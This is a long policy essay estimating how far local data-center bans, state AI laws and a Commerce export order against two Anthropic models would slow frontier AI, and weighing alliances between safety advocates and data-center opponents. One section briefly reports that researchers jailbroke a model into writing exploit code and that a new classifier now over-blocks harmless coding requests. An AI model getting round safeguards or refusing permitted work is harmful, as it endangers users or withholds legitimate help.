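Moving a project to another site also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data center takes one to three years to build, although the Colossus data center in Memphis took only 122 days. A developer with a second site ready might lose a few months, while one that has to find new land and power could lose years.

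Singapore's experience suggests that data centers can move abroad too. Its government paused new ones from 2019 to 2022 over concerns about energy and land. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that building in the region continued, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

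Some of the largest new sites are very close to Singapore. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A site at Nusajaya, just over the border in Malaysia, grew from 34,000 at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. Seven months earlier, the largest AI data center in the world had only 300,000. A site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam had 84,000 by April 2026.

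It's unclear how much of this growth the pause caused. Epoch AI's first figures for both sites date from more than two years after the pause ended, when demand for AI was much higher. Malaysia and Indonesia also have far more land than Singapore, so companies would probably have built there anyway. The pause didn't stop the region's growth, but may have slowed it.

Other countries could easily host the projects that American moratoriums have delayed so far, but they would struggle to replace the whole American industry. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts over five years. At the pace SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027, the United States would add that extra 2.3 gigawatts in about three weeks. The Middle East projection may be too low, since Epoch AI expects one site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100 equivalents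 by the start of 2028. Even so, American companies would need years to move most of their planned construction abroad.

The US government can also restrict exports of advanced chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a national moratorium would do so for countries without comparable AI rules, to stop developers from moving there.

### Training sites and inference sites

Companies use data centers to train models and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. Masley estimates that frontier training takes place on perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no local refusal that has stopped one. These campuses mostly need power and empty land, so companies often build them where there are few neighbors. Masley concludes that opponents mainly affect where companies do inference. That could make AI slower, more expensive and less available without making the best models less capable.

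Project Jupiter, which local opponents helped to delay, may be a partial exception. Epoch AI lists a large New Mexico site, evidently Project Jupiter, that Oracle owns and OpenAI will use. OpenAI might have used it for training, inference or both.

Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the company rewards the successful ones. Producing those attempts is a form of inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check whether AI companies have slowed down. It counts running models for research as capabilities work, along with experiments on algorithms and generating or filtering data. A company that loses an inference site may therefore do less research too.

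An AI company that loses computing power could maintain model development by serving fewer customers. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half for customers and half for developing new models. If it loses 6 units, it can keep development at 50 by cutting customers' share to 44, a reduction of 12%. Raising prices or slowing responses might be enough. Epoch AI estimated that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years just by giving training a larger share of the compute they have.

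Frontier developers could also take compute from other parts of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably have less than half of the world's total. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but their frontier AI groups may get only about half of that, because the companies also need chips to serve cloud customers and recommend content. In a shortage, Google could move chips from its cloud business to its own models, and other developers could outbid smaller companies for data center space.

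MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that existing models are already good enough for almost all ordinary business uses, and that companies keep training better ones mainly because they fear their rivals. In their view, if a data center shortage made training more expensive for everyone, companies would have less to fear from rivals and could use their compute for inference, which earns the revenue.

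This is plausible for a national shortage, but it doesn't apply well to a local refusal. If a county blocks one company's project, that company's rivals can keep training, so it has even more reason to protect its own. Revenue might matter more over several years, because a company that keeps turning away customers will have less money for its next model.

Dividing compute differently could affect frontier AI much more than losing a few data centers. Dean and Larsen imagine a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and gives more to customers. If compute doubles every year, that cut would set research compute back by about 21 months, even with every data center still open. Their percentages are invented, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a snapshot of its actual division of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development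 inside frontier labs*. If other companies regularly published the same information, outsiders could see whether training or customers get less compute in a shortage.

### Better algorithms

Models also improve because researchers find ways to get more from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than added compute to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models, with less than 10^26 operations each, far less than outsiders had assumed.

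A training run of 10^26 operations would take about four days on the whole Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had 690,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026. This is assuming that training achieves 40% of an H100 chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. A shortage of buildings is therefore unlikely to prevent a single training run of that size. It's more likely to limit the many experiments that come before it and the number of customers a company can serve afterwards.

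Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models gives an example of progress without better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. Much of the improvement came from large-scale reinforcement learning, a second stage that also uses compute but didn't depend on ever larger pretraining runs.

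*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company could match this year's model next year with a sixth of the compute. Sixfold is about 2.6 doublings, so if compute also doubles once a year, the two together make 3.6 doublings a year, or one every 3.3 months. Using 3.3 months instead of 12 in the delay formula reduces the 16-day delay to four or five days.

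That assumes researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate with less compute. They probably wouldn't, because testing ideas takes compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements also work better at larger scale. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique saves 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company with less compute would get less from such a technique.

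Small-scale tests support a lower estimate than sixfold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The tests left out the companies' secret methods, reinforcement learning and anything that helps only in large runs, so 1.9 is probably too low for frontier models. Even at that rate, the 16-day delay would fall to about eight days.

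### Narayanan's estimate

Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would probably delay AI progress by only 5 to 10 hours. Masley says the estimate assumes, among other things, that no developer builds a blocked data center elsewhere. Some would, so the true delay should be shorter.

The delay formula gives a similar result under reasonable assumptions, though Narayanan may have calculated it differently. The table compares a state that has 2% of the country's new data centers with Texas, which SemiAnalysis expects to have a 30% share in 2028. It assumes that capacity doubles every year, that algorithms improve sixfold a year regardless of compute, and that a fifth of the blocked capacity would have gone to developing frontier models.

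| Step | Average state | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year's additions | 2% | 30% |
| Share of total capacity | 1% | 15% |
| Delay in capacity | 5 days | 2.8 months |
| Delay after allowing for better algorithms | 35 hours | 24 days |
| Delay if a fifth of the capacity was for frontier development | 7 hours | 4 to 5 days |

The assumption that a fifth of the blocked capacity was for frontier development is a guess, and the estimated delay is roughly proportional to that share. But even if all of the capacity was for frontier development, the delay for an average state stays below two days. An estimate in hours is therefore believable for most states, but not for Texas.

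According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, citing concerns about AI that improves itself. The delay affected only one company, but it was much longer than any delay the bans in the table would cause.

### A national freeze

A national freeze would have a much larger effect. If the United States added no data center capacity for a year in which capacity would otherwise have doubled, it would fall 12 months behind on capacity. With algorithms still improving sixfold a year, AI progress would be about 3.3 months behind. If half of that algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute, the delay would be nearly eight months.

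Forecasters used a model of AI progress to simulate a permanent halt to growth in training and research compute. Halting growth at the start of 2027 delayed the arrival of AI able to automate coding from 2030 to 2039. Halting it at the start of 2029 caused a delay of only about a year, because companies had built much more compute by then. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that an early freeze would slow AI much more than a late one.

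Both calculations exaggerate the effect of a typical moratorium, because compute wouldn't stop growing immediately. Companies could put newer chips in existing data centers. If the moratorium covered only new approvals, they could also finish buildings already under construction, so compute might keep growing for a year or more. Meanwhile, they could arrange sites abroad unless the government restricted chip exports. Purser expects a national moratorium might slow data center growth somewhat but wouldn't stop AI development. Masley is less dismissive and says a national moratorium with strict export controls is the main way his skepticism could be wrong.

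### Bans that spread, and bans on training sites

The best objection to these small estimates is that the effect of an average ban doesn't reliably predict the effect of widespread bans. A ban in one state does little partly because other states will take the projects. As more states refuse, developers have fewer places to go, so a later ban could stop projects that an earlier one would only have moved.

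Bans may already be spreading this way. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and by one estimate, 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause. If the country lost all of that 41% for a year, total capacity would be about a fifth lower and four months behind. A second year would increase the delay to more than six months. These are upper limits, because many projects already have permits and some of the others would move.

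A ban could also block one of the few large training sites, such as Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, when the next-largest site, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should have 3.5 million. If officials had refused Hyperion, growth in the size of the largest site would have fallen only about two and a half weeks behind its usual pace. But Meta's next-largest site on Epoch's list should have about 1 million, so Meta could have fallen about 13 months behind that pace unless it found another site or spread its training across several.

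A single refusal could therefore delay one company by a year without slowing the frontier much, because its rivals would continue. To slow the frontier, opponents would have to block several companies' largest sites at about the same time. It's probably too late to block the campuses due in 2027, but many of those due in 2029 or later still need local approval.

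## What AI safety law has stopped, and what Washington can override

A typical state ban on data centers would delay frontier AI by hours or days, unless many other states did the same. The effect of AI safety statutes is even harder to find, with no documented case by early December 2026 of a company delaying, changing or withdrawing a model because of one. In June, the US government used export controls, not a safety statute, to make Anthropic switch off its two newest models for more than two weeks.

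### What the statutes require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research group CSIS, finds an emerging consensus in such laws on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's plan for testing its models for severe dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, and for responding to the results. The European Union's AI Act goes further than these state laws.

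| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year | No |
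| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU |

The state laws rely on publicity and fines. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the threshold.

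SB 53 could still delay a release indirectly, because it makes a large developer liable for breaking its own safety framework. If a company has promised not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a certain test, California can fine it for releasing one early. But the company can change that promise, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

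Legislators in California and New York tried to go further. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it from the final law.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A critical audit might embarrass a company into postponing a release, but the company doesn't need the auditor's approval.

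The EU doesn't require approval before release either, but the European Commission can act afterwards. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures, as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

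In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A recall would end sales in the EU, but the developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

The Commission has been cautious so far, and there is no public record of it restricting a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

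### Which laws have delayed models

The best evidence on delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the AI policy research group GovAI. It checks whether 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 reached Europe as soon as they reached the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK.

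The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays or non-releases. In nine cases the main cause was something other than regulation, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

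Most of these delays would not have slowed frontier AI development, because the company had already built the model and was selling it in the United States. Claude 3 Opus was the only delayed model that was the highest-ranked of its time. It reached EU users of Anthropic's website 71 days late, but European developers could build applications with it from the first day.

GovAI's study ends before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and its method can't detect a rule that delays a model everywhere at once. If SB 53 led a company to spend another month testing a model before releasing it worldwide, the model would reach Paris and San Francisco on the same day, and the study would record no delay.

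Companies also rarely explain the timing of their model releases, so the statutes may have had effects that outsiders can't see. The New York and Illinois laws can't have changed much yet, because neither takes effect until 2027.

GovAI found no public releases that companies delayed in Europe or withheld from it in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now restrict European access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

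### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off all users that night. Its other models stayed available.

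Officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The official also said Anthropic had not paused the release when the administration asked it to. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

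Anthropic thought the reaction was out of proportion. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that the weaker models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but if its tests were sound, the order did little to keep that ability from foreign users.

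The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In its letter, the Commerce Department also allowed foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic to use the model, according to Tech Policy Press. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

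The order did change the product. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to future models that surpass the most capable existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

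### A doubtful use of export law

Commerce's letter was an "is informed" letter, which it uses to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes an unprecedented use of export law.

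Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order might have lost in court. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but the order covered all foreigners. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Whether someone who uses a model has received an export is a harder legal question. "Releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

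The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and use them to train a similar model, a method called distillation. The essay's answer is that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exclude finished programs. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had settled the question.

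In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic House members also questioned the process, asking what evidence Commerce had used, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had skipped a public notice process that the statute requires.

The order was a national restriction based on possible harm, so it resembles safety regulation. But it applied to one company, and Commerce had published no standard that other developers could follow. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except such private orders. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process.

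The government still had no such process by the autumn. An executive order of June 2 set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and explicitly avoided licensing. The White House finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The administration also used informal pressure to delay a model's release, again without relying on a safety statute. In late June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, though it said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to Gizmodo.

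### Hours and years

Commerce's order to Anthropic took effect far faster than any local ban. Users around the world lost access to Fable within hours, and Commerce didn't need to hold a public meeting first. The town board in Lysander, New York, heard from residents at a public meeting before adopting its moratorium, which could reduce computing power only years later, when the proposed data center would have opened.

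The order was also more precise than a county's refusal of a data center, which blocks every use of the building, including hospital records and online shopping. Commerce could target two models while the same company continued to offer its others.

This speed and precision were possible because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, so it could cut off every customer at once. It couldn't have done that if it had published the models' weights.

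But the order did not clearly slow the development of frontier AI. Anthropic kept its computers and could still train new models. A longer order might have had more effect, since the order kept the company's foreign employees away from its best models. The case shows that the federal government can stop people from using a model almost immediately, but not that it can delay the development of new ones.

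### California's nuclear moratorium

Washington can also stop states from regulating AI. Congress can preempt a state law explicitly, or regulate a subject so thoroughly that states can't add their own rules. A state law is also preempted if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The most useful precedent for data centers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California stopped certifying new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law already governed nuclear safety.

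The Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate safety. But Congress had left states their traditional authority over electricity, so they could still decide whether they needed more power plants, what type to build, how to use land and what rates to charge. The Court therefore had to decide whether California's moratorium concerned safety or economics.

California said the law was about economics. Reactors kept their used fuel in storage pools, and without permanent disposal the pools could fill up and force the reactors to close. Customers might then have to pay for an expensive plant that had stopped producing power. The Court accepted this explanation and upheld the law.

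The justices also found no conflict with federal licensing. The NRC allowed utilities to build reactors but didn't require them to, so a utility could obey both state and federal law by building something else. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs".

### Can a state relabel its motive?

In *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, the legal scholar Dan Tarlock (1983) supported the Court's decision but called the law's economic purpose a fiction. Radioactive waste is expensive largely because it is dangerous, so a rule about the cost of waste is also a rule about safety. In his view, the Court had pieced together helpful quotations from a well-crafted legislative record. Another state with the same fears but less careful lawyers might lose a similar case.

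Laurence Tribe, the Harvard professor who represented California, had outlined the state's legal strategy in a 1979 article. The legislature had passed the moratorium just before a public vote on a stricter nuclear measure, partly to make that measure less appealing. Voters rejected the stricter measure, but its presence on the ballot suggests that legislators were responding to more than electricity bills.

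Two justices would have avoided the problem by letting a state refuse new reactors even for safety reasons. The other seven did not adopt that view, so a state's stated purpose still mattered.

Later cases show that relabelling a safety law doesn't always protect it. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that could have closed the Vermont Yankee reactor, because it found that legislators were mainly worried about radiation. One legislator had suggested on the record that they find another word for "safety". In 2019, however, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and three of the justices in the majority refused to look for a hidden motive.

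Data center opponents have less need to relabel their objections than California did. A 300-megawatt data center uses a lot of power whether its computers train AI models or store photographs, so a county can object to the power use without mentioning AI. A county whose officials filled the record with warnings about losing control of AI would be at greater risk, because a company could quote those warnings in court if federal law had displaced state AI safety rules.

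### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has not passed an AI statute comparable to the Atomic Energy Act. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told federal agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with AI laws the administration disliked.

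The order treats data centers differently from AI models. It directed White House advisers to draft a bill preempting state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. But it barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, states' own use of AI, or computing and data center infrastructure. The infrastructure exception doesn't cover general permitting reforms, so the advisers could still recommend changes that make data centers easier to build.

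This exception limits only what the advisers may recommend. Congress can ignore it, and a later president can revoke it.

The executive order also can't cancel a state law by itself. Federal agencies can preempt state law when Congress has given them the authority, but Congress has not given any agency general authority over AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is too broad as a general rule. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

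The most developed bill is a draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, as Tech Times reports in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

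House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress had not passed the draft or any other general preemption of state AI laws by early December, so SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect in January.

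### Which local powers would survive

The 1983 ruling suggests how courts might treat different measures if Congress displaced state rules on AI development but said nothing about data centers.

| Measure | Likely to survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A state makes developers publish safety frameworks | No | The rule directly concerns AI development |
| A county refuses to rezone farmland because of noise and water use | Yes | The county would have the same objection to a noisy factory |
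| A utility commission makes large users pay for their own substations | Yes | The charge depends on the load, not on what the computers do |
| A county approves a data center but forbids training frontier models there | Probably not | The condition regulates AI development through a land permit |
| A county refuses a data center and cites the danger of losing control of AI | Unclear | The result may depend on whether a court examines motives |

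Ordinary powers over land use and utility rates would probably survive federal preemption, and a general federal policy of promoting AI wouldn't be enough to override them. But the powers most likely to survive are the least useful for safety. A county could block a data center, but it probably couldn't approve one on the condition that its owner test its models for dangerous abilities.

This prediction is less certain than the nuclear precedent suggests. The Court relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that preserves state and local authority over the generation and sale of electricity, and an AI law might have no such section. If Congress overrode every state law "relating to" AI development, a company could argue that this includes bans on AI data centers. Courts have sometimes read that phrase very broadly in other statutes.

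Congress could also preempt local control of land directly, as it has before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 mostly leaves decisions about where cell towers go to local governments, but they can't refuse a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. A similar AI law could let counties reject data centers over noise but not over fear of AI. Congress could go further and let a federal agency overrule refusals, as it has for some transmission lines.

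State legislatures can also limit local power. Arkansas, for example, protected crypto miners from discriminatory local rules and electricity rates. Even if a federal AI law left land use to the states, a state legislature could still override its counties.

The federal government can also avoid some local refusals without preempting state or local law. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for AI data centers. County zoning generally can't keep a federal project off federal land. But a private developer there may still need state permits, and a large data center needs a source of power.

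## Whether AI safety advocates should join the data center fights

Local bans on data centers would barely slow frontier AI, and counties probably can't use them to make companies test their models. So these bans do little directly for AI safety advocates, who work to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. An alliance with data center opponents might still help the advocates politically, because the opponents have large numbers, local organizations and a record of winning votes.

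AI safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with local opponents of data centers. Some want to join the opposition, and some would support only selected demands, such as disclosure. Others would keep the two causes separate, or even defend data centers against local bans.

### The case for joining

Safety advocates have struggled to draw crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Opposition to data centers is much larger. By April, 268 local Facebook groups had more than 360,000 members in 37 states, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026). Membership had quadrupled since December.

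That count comes from a report that Evitable, an AI safety group, published with two other organizations, including the Coalition for Responsible Data Center Development. Evitable's chief executive, David Krueger, said he wanted to show people how they could support residents in these fights.

Joining a Facebook group takes little effort, so the 360,000 may overstate the movement's strength. Humans First, a group that wants stricter AI rules and mainly mobilizes conservatives, organized a national day of protest against data centers on July 18. Techstrong IT reported that some rallies drew only a dozen people and others several dozen.

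Alex McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination", including concerns about children and data centers.

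McCoy's point about money looks less certain after the November elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which safety and populist ones spent $44.4 million. But super PACs are only one form of political influence, and they can't turn out large numbers of residents for a town hall.

*Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser 2026) argues that people who really believe AI could cause a catastrophe should make some compromises on their preferred policies to prevent one. An advocate who dislikes construction bans might therefore support them to gain allies. This argument holds only if the alliance makes a catastrophe less likely, which is the point in dispute.

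An essay in The Guardian (2026) presents blocked data centers as leverage for winning AI safety rules. Karpf similarly calls data center activism a "bankshot" in *Data Center Activism as a Strategic Lever for AI Backlash*, but considers local fights an "imperfect vessel" for the wider backlash against AI.

Residents can trade their opposition to a data center for safety rules only if they are willing to accept the data center once they get the rules. According to Food & Water Watch, the national Stop Data Centers Coalition has united around the demand "No New Data Centers!" A company can't meet that demand by testing its models for safety.

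### What opponents object to

Safety advocates could ally with residents more easily if residents already feared AI than if they mostly feared higher bills. Three sets of polls are often cited on this, but the pollsters asked different questions. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy et al., 2026) report results from early 2026. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports Heatmap's latest figures.

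| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Favor or oppose a data center in your area "to support artificial intelligence" | 71% opposed |
| Pew, January | Are data centers mostly good or bad for the environment, home energy costs, nearby quality of life, local jobs and local tax revenue | 39% said bad for the environment, 38% for energy costs, 30% for quality of life |
| Heatmap, August | Support or oppose a data center "near where you live" | 75% opposed |

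The Pew survey can't show whether people object to AI, because none of its five questions was about AI. Heatmap didn't ask people for their reasons either, although the introduction to its question mentions AI along with the internet and apps, according to an earlier Heatmap article.

Gallup's evidence is better because its second survey, in April, let people explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* reports that 14% had negative views of AI and 13% had specific concerns about it, such as misuse, ethics or privacy.

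Gallup didn't say how many people gave both answers, so Masley puts the share who mentioned AI between 14% and 27%. He concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves. But 12% gave a third answer, about jobs or AI replacing workers. If nobody gave more than one of the three answers, as many as 39% could have had AI in mind, though some of the 12% may have meant that data centers create few local jobs.

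Changes over time also suggest that local effects matter more than fear of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in a survey ending in March to 61% in one ending in July, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 40%. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the increase. Existing fear might still have contributed if people who already disliked AI learned that they could stop a data center.

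Polls conflict on whether people who use or like AI also accept data centers. Annenberg found that 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never used AI. But Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 54% of people who used AI at least weekly favored data centers in their area, as did 68% of those who described AI as innovative or helpful. The 68% figure is based on only about 140 people, so it could easily be off by eight points. Fox also reported almost no neutral respondents, while a quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center.

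Only 8% of data center opponents in a poll of 6,800 Americans said they live near one, according to Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026). The rest could object to AI in general, but they could also be worried about a future project or about costs that a utility spreads across a whole state.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) helps reconcile these results. It asked 3,200 adults how much five factors, including "AI development", influenced their opinion. Close to 80% of opponents said they had considered all five. When opponents gave reasons in their own words, however, the most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". Many people seem to count AI as a reason when someone suggests it, but it isn't the first one they think of.

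The researchers also asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Someone who opposes a data center mainly because AI might escape human control would presumably not accept $10,000. The 22% may include some people with that fear, along with people who don't want to live near a data center.

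AI is probably the main reason for a minority of opponents and a secondary reason for many more. If 14% of the opponents in Gallup's poll have negative views of AI, that minority would be about 10% of all adults, or more than 25 million people. But people can view AI negatively without worrying about losing control of it. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction and similar dangers ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

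### Masley's objections

Masley worries about advanced AI but thinks the backlash is "neutral to somewhat negative" for AI safety, though he says he is unsure.

One of Masley's objections is that many popular claims about data centers are false. A widely repeated figure of 267%, for example, is the rise in a wholesale electricity price at one point on the New York grid, but politicians have presented it as a rise in household bills. Safety advocates already ask people to believe surprising things about the future, and Masley argues that if they repeat claims they know to be wrong about water or electricity, serious people will doubt the rest of what they say. He also thinks someone who has learned to see AI as useless and wasteful will find it harder to see it as powerful and dangerous.

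Advocates can join a campaign without repeating its false claims. Evitable's report with local opponents emphasized secret land deals and the size of the projects, and Masley himself says air pollution from xAI's data center in Memphis is a real problem. He knows of no AI safety group that promotes the false claims. Joining is less risky because advocates don't have to endorse everything their allies say, but the public may assume they do.

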